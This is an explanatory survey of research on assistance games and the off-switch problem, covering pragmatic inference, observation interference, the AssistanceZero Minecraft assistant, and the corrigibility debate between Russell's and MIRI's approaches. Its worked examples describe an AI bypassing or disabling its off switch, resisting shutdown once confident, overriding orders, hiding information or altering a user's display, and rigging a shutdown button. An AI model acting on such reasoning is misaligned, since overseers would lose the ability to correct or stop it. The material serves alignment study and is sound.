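The robot in this experiment treated each demonstration as expert behavior rather than as teaching, so all the improvement came from the human. A robot can improve further if it assumes the human is choosing actions to inform it. Researchers call such a robot pragmatic and such a human pedagogic, terms also used in the study of how people teach and talk.

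*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with blocks in which this is decisive. A person and a robot have stacked one block on another, and each has one more to place, with the person going first. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

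Suppose the robot starts with a 25 per cent belief in the wide shape, and the person, who does want the wide shape, puts her block at the side. A robot using ordinary IRL reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, and someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time, since either block can go first. Its belief in the wide shape becomes

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

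That is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have been sure she wanted the tall shape and would have completed it with a block at the side. Whatever she does, she gets the wrong shape. This happens whenever the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability below one third, and assuming she is more rational doesn't help.

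A pragmatic robot also considers the move the teacher didn't make. If she wanted the tall shape, she would have put her block on top, which would have left no doubt, because a block at the side leaves some risk that the robot will misunderstand. Since she didn't put it on top, the robot infers that she wants the wide shape. If the teacher is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain after one move.

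Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning ("what would she have done if she were teaching me?") solves the whole game optimally under two conditions. Each goal must have a different best signalling action, and signalling must not reduce the human's reward. In such games, computing time grows only with the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. The office-supplies game fails both conditions, since it has only three signals for a continuum of goals, and a person with θ = 0.49 loses 0.02 of reward by sending her signal.

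The pragmatic robot can go wrong when the person isn't trying to teach it. Someone who wants the tall shape and gives no thought to the robot will place her block at the side half the time, and the robot will then conclude that she wants the wide shape and build it. If a quarter of people want the wide shape and nobody is teaching, the ordinary IRL robot earns 1.5 on average and the pragmatic robot 1.25. When people do teach, the pragmatic robot earns the full 2.

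Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic robots are at least more responsive, because the person has some action that gets her what she wants, whatever the robot believed beforehand. That is an advantage for anyone who wants to stay in control of a machine, but she has to know which action to take. They checked the method by calculation on the block example, not with human participants.

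### Learning first, or helping while learning

*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* recalls that one rough idea for alignment before assistance games was to collect a huge record of human behaviour, infer a reward function from it with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and then train an AI to maximise that function. In an assistance game, a single policy covers both learning and optimising, so the robot chooses what to do now knowing that more evidence will come later. Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two designs in 2020 and argued for assistance.

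Suppose the owner is out of the room for one step, and when she returns the robot can ask what she wants without reducing the reward. As before, the robot is 60 per cent sure she wants coffee, the right drink is worth 10 and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. Boiling water takes one step. A robot that finishes learning before it acts will wait, ask, boil the water and then pour, earning 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. A robot that has to settle on its best guess now will boil the water and pour coffee, earning 0.6 × 10 × 0.9 = 5.4 on average. The assistance robot boils the water while she is out, because either drink needs it, and asks her when she returns. That earns 10 × 0.9 = 9.

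The robot will also leave the only clean mug empty until she is back, because pouring early has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong and it expects to find out soon what she wants. It does this without a separate rule about keeping options open.

A robot that learns a person's preferences in a separate phase has to choose its questions before anyone knows which decisions will come up. It might ask whether she takes milk in her tea, and then find that there is no milk in the house. A robot in an assistance game asks about milk only if she wants tea, there is milk and the answer would change what it does.

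A designer could get some of these benefits more easily by letting a reward learner alternate between short periods of learning and acting, but the learner would still have no reason to boil water in advance unless it planned around what it was about to learn. A drawback of the assistance robot's planning is that it requires predicting how the owner will behave as well as interpreting what she has done. If the robot mistakenly expects her to speak up when something is wrong, it may take an action it would otherwise have checked with her first.

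### Why a perfectly helpful assistant might hide things

In the 2016 game, both players see the whole state of the world, but real people and machines don't. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether an assistant that shares the human's goals exactly would ever have a reason to keep information from her. They count an action as interference if it gives her a less informative view than some other action with the same effects on the world.

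Sometimes the best assistant shows the human its own failures. In one example, the assistant tries to install software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which scores 1 if the software is there and -2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would score -0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and scores 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked and scores 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, where earlier work found an incentive to hide error messages because they lower the rating. They also prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human sees.

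They also found three situations in which interference pays.

In the first case, the assistant knows something it can't tell the user. She asks for a list of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant can see which ones are incompatible with her other software. Its best policy is to delete those from the list, so that whatever she picks will work. If it could send her a message, it wouldn't need to delete anything. And if she knows that its policy is to delete exactly the incompatible versions, the shorter list gives her more information than the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is defined over whole policies in this way, there is always an optimal solution that avoids it.

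In the second example, which is harder to like, a human is choosing between two computers that both have good ordinary processors, so the assistant can't learn from her choice whether she prefers those or graphics processors. Because it will later have to make that choice for her, it alters the display to make one of the two look like a graphics machine and watches which one she picks, in effect running an experiment on her. She could avoid this by using her choice as a code, picking the first machine if she prefers graphics processors and the second if not, but no real person would do that. If she and the assistant can communicate in both directions, she can just say what she prefers, and the assistant doesn't need to alter the display.

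The third comes from human error. A command has two flags, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 more than the other. The assistant can show her either a full manual page, from which she learns which flag is better and by how much, or a summary that leaves out the amount. With β = 1, she earns about 3.86 on average after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary. Emmons and colleagues explain this by the manual being complicated and easy to misread, but the calculation doesn't include the manual's length. The difference arises because the noisily rational model assumes that people make more mistakes when they think less is at stake. She gets careless if she learns that only 1 is at stake, but after reading the summary she expects an average of 4 and stays alert. To keep her attention, an assistant built on that model would hide how little a decision matters, which would help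 only if people really behave that way.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, just less certain ones. That holds if she reasons ideally, but a user who took the altered display at face value would be wrong about which computers were available. So a machine that shares a person's goals won't necessarily be candid with her. Good channels of communication help a great deal, although Emmons and colleagues point out that messages take time and people don't always understand them.

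### A house in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with perhaps ten or twenty possible rewards. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled a much larger game, in which a human builds a house in a Minecraft-like world and an assistant helps without knowing what the house should look like. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and more than 20,000 possible actions, though usually only a few actions are allowed at any moment. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and a mistake loses 1.

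They first trained the assistant with a simulated human, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were mostly wrong and mostly lowered its reward, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best version built only 7 per cent of the house. Some versions were rewarded only for the assistant's own blocks, which the researchers warn could be dangerous because such an assistant may gain by stopping the human from building.

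AssistanceZero separates predicting the human's goal from choosing how to act on it. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. That search requires the outcome and reward of each move, which here depend on the human's hidden goal. So Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from the history of play, which block belongs in each cell, what the human will do next, which moves look promising, and how much reward is still to come. The search uses these predictions to plan. After training, the assistant could do just as well with the network alone.

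They also needed a simulated human to train the assistant with. Simulated builders that had learned to maximise reward, including one that was close to noisily rational, predicted real people's moves very poorly. These builders finished 96 or 97 per cent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 per cent. The best model, which imitated recordings of five people over 18 building sessions and added some search, finished 44 per cent. Fitting the human model to data clearly mattered, and it took only a small amount of data, though the task was narrow.

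For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained two assistants the way companies train chatbots and coding tools. One learned to predict what a builder would do next and acted when it was confident, rather like autocomplete. For the other, they trained the same network further to imitate an expert human helper (supervised fine-tuning). The results with the simulated human were as follows.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
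| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and they broke a block or two off the top, it removed the rest of the row.

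This is good evidence that reward uncertainty can produce a useful assistant when there are too many possible goals to list. It is weaker evidence that assistance games beat RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't run full RLHF. They explain that RLHF would need raters to judge single moves, and nobody can say whether one step left is better than one step up. Their fine-tuned assistant also learned from very few human examples.

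They sketch how to apply the method to language models. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and would get no reward for fooling the simulated user. It could still gain by fooling the judge, whose verdict would be a proxy reward.

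### What can be proved about learning to cooperate

AssistanceZero has no guarantee. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove one for a simpler game that is played many times. In each round, the human sees her preference for that round and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both get a shared reward. The two start with no common language, so her actions have to signal her preference as well as earn reward directly.

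Even a small game with ten possible human preferences and five actions on each side has 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible combinations of human and assistant policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found a structure that makes the search manageable. An assistant's policy is a list of pairs, each matching a human action with a response, and the human uses whichever pair best suits her preference. A new pair adds less when the list already contains good ones. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and they have fast approximate methods for problems that have it.

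The algorithms guarantee the players at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as play goes on. The total shortfall over T rounds grows like T^(3/4), or like √T if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new policy through a string of actions. No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture about the limits of computing is false. The "optimal" in the title therefore refers to the best worst-case guarantee that is feasible to compute, which can be well short of the best outcome.

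Two assumptions limit what this means for Russell's programme. First, the human also has to follow an algorithm, and hers is harder than the assistant's because she has to work out the best joint policy and play her half of it. Second, the assistant sees the reward after every round, which it never does in the 2016 game. If that reward were a user's rating, the guarantee would cover ratings and not what the user wants.

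### What the games leave out

In every one of these tasks, someone wrote down the set of possible goals, and the true goal was in it. The experimenters gave the Minecraft builders a particular house to build, and success meant matching it block by block. Nobody has a specification that exact for what they want from a doctor or a government. Each game also had only one human, so the machine never had to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

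The human also knows θ from the start. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption and studied a robot that helps someone who is still learning what she likes by trying things. Methods that assume her choices are nearly optimal can fail here. If she orders an unfamiliar tea to find out how it tastes, a robot that mistakes the order for a preference may keep serving it to her.

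## Why an uncertain machine would accept being switched off

The off-switch game is an assistance game reduced to a single decision. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used it to study when a robot that could stop a person from switching it off would have a reason to allow it. Hadfield-Menell later told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the paper was partly a reply to people who kept telling Russell they could simply turn a machine off.

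### One decision, three moves

The robot has an action in mind that is worth U to the human. She knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- it acts at once, bypassing her, which is worth U;
- it tells her what it would like to do and waits, and she either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0;
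- it switches itself off, which is worth 0.

Because this is an assistance game, the robot's payoff is whatever the human gets. Its incentive to wait, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's belief and π(U) is the probability that she lets an action worth U go ahead.

Suppose the kitchen robot is considering clearing out the freezer. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that its owner would be glad, making the job worth 40, and a 30 per cent chance that she is saving something in there, making it worth −60. Clearing the freezer at once is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 on average. If the robot waits for her decision and she always chooses correctly, the job goes ahead only when it is worth 40, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28 on average. The incentive to wait is 28 − 10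 = 18.

### The theorem and its corollary

The main theorem assumes a rational human, who allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Under this assumption, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

If the human is rational, waiting is worth U or 0, whichever is larger. This is never less than either, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. Waiting is better than acting by the expected harm she prevents, which is 0.3 × 60 = 18 in the freezer example. It is better than the robot switching itself off by the expected benefit she allows, which is 28. Δ is the smaller of these two differences, 18.

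The argument still works if the robot is very confident, but the incentive to wait shrinks. A robot that is 99 per cent sure its owner would be glad gets 39 from acting and 39.6 from waiting, so the incentive falls from 18 to 0.6.

A robot that is certain of a job's value has no positive incentive to wait for the human's decision. If it is sure the job is worth 40, acting gives 40 and waiting gives 40 times the probability that she agrees, so waiting can at best tie. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state in a corollary that, for a robot that is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. This applies even when the robot is wrong, so a robot that is sure of the 40 when the truth is −60 has just as little reason to wait.

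The tie is also fragile. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that if asking reduces the payoff at all, a robot that is certain what the human wants never waits, even when the human is perfectly rational. In the paper's 1,000 simulations, a robot saw 30 noisy comparisons from a simulated human and then had to act, ask or do nothing. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never asked. Robots that kept a probability distribution sometimes asked, and how roughly they approximated the distribution made little difference. A system that doesn't represent its own uncertainty can therefore fail to defer even when it is badly informed about what people want.

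### Why the switch has to carry information

Decision theorists have long known that free information can't make a rational agent worse off on average, since the agent can always ignore it. The theorem applies this result to the off switch. The robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive or negative, and for the freezer robot that information is worth 18.

The robot defers because it thinks the human presses the switch when the action is bad. If the switch were pressed at random, the robot would learn nothing from it. Suppose the freezer robot's switch is faulty and cuts out half the time, whatever the robot is doing. Waiting is then worth half of 10, or 5, so the robot would do better to bypass the switch. The same is true if the robot believes the human's choices have nothing to do with U.

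### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the clear-out is good or bad. Waiting is now worth

0.7 × 40 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 60 × e = 28 − 46e.

Waiting is worth more than the 10 from acting as long as e is below 18/46, or about 0.39, so the robot should wait even for an owner who is wrong a third of the time. For the robot that is 99 per cent sure, waiting is worth 39.6 − 40.2e, which beats acting only if e is below about 0.015. The same owner, erring one time in twenty, would get to decide with the first robot but not with the second.

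Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the noisily rational model, in which mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. They assumed that the robot's belief about U is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and showed that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π′(U) is how quickly her probability of approving rises as the action gets better, and a correction is any choice she makes that overrides the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overrode it at random, and the term before it is what the robot gains because her overrides depend on how good the action is.

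Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found that the robot waits for the human exactly when |μ| is at most βσ²/2, where μ is the value it expects from the action, σ is the standard deviation of that value, and β is the human's reliability. (Both papers use β for the inverse, so that a larger β means a less reliable human.) If μ is 10 and σ is 20, the robot will wait for anyone whose β is at least 0.05, which includes a person who wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 38 times in 100. If σ is halved to 10, the minimum β quadruples to 0.2, and the person can make that mistake only about 12 times in 100.

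A machine is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car with a young child on board. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely, and the toddler would struggle to notice a fault, let alone deal with it.

The formula uses the car's own estimates, so a car that was overconfident or underrated its passenger would treat a competent adult the way it should treat the toddler. Filan told Hadfield-Menell that deference based on such a calculation made him nervous, because the machine could be wrong about what he wants. He would prefer a machine that did what he said even when it thought he was mistaken.

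Making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, as designers might do for safety, can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy reading of what each customer wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait, but the robot became less useful because it could no longer tell which actions were worth proposing. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is a concern for capable systems with many options.

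### Which mistakes matter

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the human is noisily rational, since neither need hold in practice. They found that five numbers determine what the robot should do: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each of those two cases. Waiting is better than acting when the expected harm the human will prevent is greater than the expected good she will block.

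The owner's two possible mistakes, vetoing a good clear-out and approving a bad one, affect the robot's choice very differently. If she stops every bad clear-out but also vetoes 60 per cent of the good ones, waiting for her is still worth 0.4 × 28 = 11.2, more than the 10 from acting without her. If she approves everything without looking, waiting is worth exactly 10, so the robot has no reason to ask her.

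Wängberg and colleagues got these results by treating the human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite of her real utility function. Benavoli and colleagues object that a person who tries to minimise her own utility is an odd model of human error. This is a fair criticism of the psychology, but it doesn't affect the calculations, because with only two options any mistake means choosing the worse one.

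### When disobedience helps

In the off-switch game, the human can only approve or refuse. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer game in which the human orders an action in every round and the robot decides whether to obey. The robot treats her orders as evidence about what she values.

If a robot's owner never makes mistakes, the best robot obeys every order. If she sometimes does, the best robot infers what she values and acts on that. On average it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys, but it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. For example, if an owner who has ordered decaf every evening for a year asks for regular tonight, she may well have misspoken, and the robot might be more likely to please her by bringing decaf.

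Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten possible actions, each described by ten features. As the robot learned, it obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were right. When the human was less reliable, the robot eventually gained more by disobeying, but this took longer because the orders were poorer evidence of what the human wanted.

All this depends on the robot having a complete list of what its owner might care about. Suppose it describes coffee only by strength and temperature, values each cup as a weighted sum of the two, and has three cups to choose from: a weak, cool one, a medium one, and a strong, hot one. Whatever the weights, one of the extreme cups scores at least as well as the medium one. If the owner orders the medium cup because it is the only decaf, no set of weights clearly favours her choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings her something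 else. It can do this on her first order, before it has learned anything about her.

In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could end up doing worse than a robot that always did as it was told. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than a robot with the right list, and still eventually learned to do as well as possible. Designers who are unsure what matters should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

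Milli and colleagues also gave the robot a way to detect that its list of features was too short. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each, it finds the preferences that would make the order most likely and checks whether it would have chosen the same action under those preferences. With a complete list, it nearly always would, because almost any single order makes sense under some set of preferences, even if the person is careless. If the robot's choices often differ from the orders, the list is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

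In his conversation with Filan, Hadfield-Menell concluded from this that calculated deference suits cases like the self-driving car, where designers can be fairly sure they have identified what matters. Where they can't be, he would want the robot to simply obey for a long initial period. This concedes a good deal to the people who want a rule, since the designers decide when the robot may start to use its own judgement.

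### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

The theorem gives the human all the relevant information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, whose co-authors include Russell, gave each side only part of it. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

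| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on 1.0, where the average is −1, and approve on 2.0, where it is +2. That earns 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the most they can achieve. The assistant therefore bypasses her half the time, even though she makes no mistakes and its goals are the same as hers.

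If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always defer without loss. Partial fixes are less dependable, and Garber and colleagues give examples in which the assistant asks *less* often after the human learns more, or once the assistant can send one extra message. This is awkward for Russell's programme, because the machines that people would most want to switch off are likely to know much that people don't.

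### What the theorem assumes

1. The robot's payoff is the human's utility and nothing else. A robot that also valued finishing the job could lose by waiting even when she was right to stop it.

2. The robot's belief gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Without both, waiting can only tie with the best alternative.

3. That belief matches the true odds. The robot will wait whether or not it does, provided it is still in doubt and trusts her judgement, but once human error enters, a bad estimate can remove the incentive, and Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) builds counterexamples on errors of this kind.

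4. The human always chooses correctly, and the robot knows it. If she doesn't, the quantities to measure are how much harm she prevents and how much good she blocks.

5. She knows everything the robot knows that bears on the choice, or the robot can tell her.

6. Asking is free. The freezer robot stops asking once a question costs more than 18, and the robot that is 99 per cent sure stops at 0.6. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, point out that people wouldn't want an assistant that asked permission before picking up every mug.

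7. There is only one round, so a robot that shuts down gives up nothing but the action she rejected. Freedman and Gleave describe a 100-round game with two possible actions. When the human responds to the first proposal by telling the robot to shut down, it does better to stay on and propose the other. Adding a third reply, "wait", removes the problem, because a human who wants to hear the other proposal can say so, and an order to shut down then means that neither action is worth having.

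8. The human's decision is the robot's only source of further information about U. If there were another, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself.

9. There is one robot and one human. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose cyber-defence systems would each wait for approval if the other were switched off. Each gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, but if only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waited gets 2. A system that expects the other to act therefore does better to act too.

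## The view that shutdown should not depend on learned values

People want an off switch in case something else goes wrong, and in a machine that learns what people want, the learning itself can go wrong. The robot in the off-switch game lets its owner decide whether to switch it off because of what it believes about her values and judgement. Researchers who put corrigibility first object that a bad enough mistake in those beliefs would stop the switch from working just when people needed it.

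Much of this work began at MIRI. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four things a corrigible agent does:

- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

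They thought that failing to produce such agents would be reason enough to abandon an approach, and they doubted that uncertainty about values would produce them. Suppose programmers build a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. The programmers expect to correct it, if necessary, by saying that they are dissatisfied. The machine might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal, and the machine is uncertain only about what satisfies people, not about that goal.

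Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deception, because a machine with a motive to deceive would look for methods that the penalty's definition had missed. They wanted a machine that never had the motive, and compared adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

### Paying a machine to accept shutdown

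To make the problem manageable, Soares and colleagues considered a machine with a single shutdown button and looked for a utility function that met five conditions:

1. The machine shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

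The simplest design gives the machine a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses a button. Suppose the machine expects a reward of 10 from continuing its work. If the shutdown reward is 3, it has a reason to hide the button. If the shutdown reward is 20, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. It leaves the button alone only if the shutdown reward is about 10, and that figure has to change whenever the reward it expects from continuing changes.

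Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, proposed utility indifference, which continually adjusts the reward for shutdown so that the machine's expected utility is always the same whether it is shut down or carries on. In the version Soares and colleagues studied, the machine shuts down on command and has no incentive merely to change the chance that someone presses the shutdown button. But it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down either. If it is writing software for construction machinery, and making the cranes obey shutdown commands takes slightly more work, it will leave that feature out, because the adjustment makes up for any utility it would lose by doing so if someone pressed the button.

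The machine may also arrange for the button to be pressed when it has bad luck. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, when the machine gets 10, and the adjustment makes shutdown worth 10 too. The machine therefore values building the arm at 10, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. A more powerful machine might commit itself to causing damage whenever it had bad luck, so that people would shut it down.

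### A sign error

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* illustrates the objection to relying on uncertainty with a numerical example. A machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. She recommends an action, and the machine decides what to do. If its code is correct, it learns the risky action's value from her recommendation and chooses well.

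In 10 per cent of cases, however, the code has a plus sign instead of a minus sign. The machine then values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ. In half of these cases, or 5 per cent of the total, θ is 1 and the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even with the best possible outcomes in the other 95 per cent, the average is −1.05, so the human has no strategy that makes the machine worth using.

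Letting her order a shutdown helps only if the code forces the machine to obey. If the faulty machine can decide whether to obey, it calculates that she has no good reason to stop it and treats the order as a mistake. If the code forces a shutdown, she can always recommend the safe action and shut the machine down if it starts on the risky one. This strategy earns 1 in the 90 per cent of cases where the code is right and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

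Carey then gave the machine a way to reach the risky action without passing the point where the button works. The faulty machine takes this detour because a fallible human might shut it down by accident, and it estimates that it would then lose 54. This makes the average negative again. A large reward for shutting down makes the correctly coded machine shut down too, which brings the average to zero. A simple form of utility indifference works if the detour has a small disadvantage for the machine, but not if it has a small advantage, for example because the machine can reuse the button's hardware.

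One answer to Carey is that the designers should have made the machine uncertain about the sign as well as θ. A shutdown order would then have been good evidence that the sign was wrong. Carey replies that designers would have to make the machine uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable.

Checks for errors can fail for the same reason as the rest of the code. Milli and colleagues devised a test in which a robot obeys at first and checks whether its model would have predicted the orders. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It watches the human choose the good one every time, concludes that it predicts her perfectly, and does the bad one from then on.

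Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that can override the rest of the machine, which should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks designers could probably build this into an assistance game, so the objection is to making the off switch depend on value learning, not to value learning itself.

### When the machine has finished learning

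A machine with no coding errors could still stop deferring once it had learned enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

Suppose a machine thinks people are equally likely to want red paperclips or yellow staples, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. If the machine makes either product, or half of each, it can expect about half of the best possible result. If it shuts down, people will pursue what they want themselves, which is better by the machine's own estimate if they would achieve more than half of that result. With thousands of possible goals, any guess is worth very little, so shutdown is better even if people would achieve only a little.

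But the machine could instead refuse to shut down, find out which product people want, and make it. This gets close to the best possible result, so it beats shutdown unless people would do nearly as well without the machine. Yudkowsky adds that a machine that can foresee this has a reason to protect itself now. The machine stops deferring once it expects no further evidence worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities.

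Making people's behaviour less informative about their values wouldn't fix this. The machine would learn more slowly, but it would also have less reason to respond when they tried to switch it off.

The freezer robot example shows how a machine defers less as it learns. A good clear-out is worth 40 and a bad one −60, and the owner is equally likely to choose wrongly in either case.

| Robot's belief that the clear-out is good | It waits only if the owner errs less often than |
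| --- | --- |
| 70% | 39% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 99% | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.15% |

An owner who is wrong one time in twenty loses the final say once the robot is about 97 per cent sure.

The natural reply is that a machine which has learned correctly doesn't need correcting. If the robot's 99 per cent estimate is accurate, waiting for this owner's approval leaves her 1.4 worse off per clear-out on average, because the good jobs she vetoes by mistake outweigh the bad ones she prevents.

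The robot may have learned wrongly. If the true chance is only 70 per cent, acting without her earns 10, while waiting would have earned 25.7. Compared with waiting, acting without her therefore gains 1.4 if the robot's estimate of 99 per cent is right and loses 15.7 if the true chance is 70 per cent. A designer who has to decide in advance should make the robot wait if there is more than about an 8 per cent chance that the true figure is 70 per cent rather than 99.

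A robot that allowed for that 8 per cent would not need such a rule, because its overall belief would drop to about 97 per cent, the level at which it starts waiting anyway. The rule matters for errors that the robot doesn't allow for, and Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely those are.

Russell told Astral Codex Ten that a machine should never be absolutely certain of something false. It could become sure that people wanted a universe of paperclips only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. If they had ruled out the true goal but left in one that gave people 99.9 per cent of the benefit, people would probably still be far better off than without the machine. He saw no problem with the machine staying on to observe if observing was guaranteed to be harmless. If it wasn't, the machine would have a reason to ask about that too.

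Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule people currently know how to state would produce values so far from human ones that maximising them would destroy everything people care about. He agreed that having a machine learn values is progress towards a machine with the right values, since a rule for learning them is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he didn't think it was progress towards a machine people can stop, because if the programmers left a line out of the rule, the machine would not let them put it back.

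Astral Codex Ten concluded that the crux is whether the machine can end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky proves his side in the exchange. Russell's 99.9 per cent figure refers to the outcome, and Cross and colleagues prove that a small error in a value function can lead to a terrible outcome under strong optimisation. Yudkowsky offers to show how any particular rule would fail, but this is not an argument that every rule must fail.

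### When the machine knows more than the human

Learning the right values wouldn't guarantee deference either. In the file-deletion example from the previous section, an assistant that wanted exactly what its user wanted did better by sometimes acting without asking, because it had information she lacked.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, telling the human more can make the assistant ask less, and a variant of the file-deletion example shows why. The user's operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant has code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

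| | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
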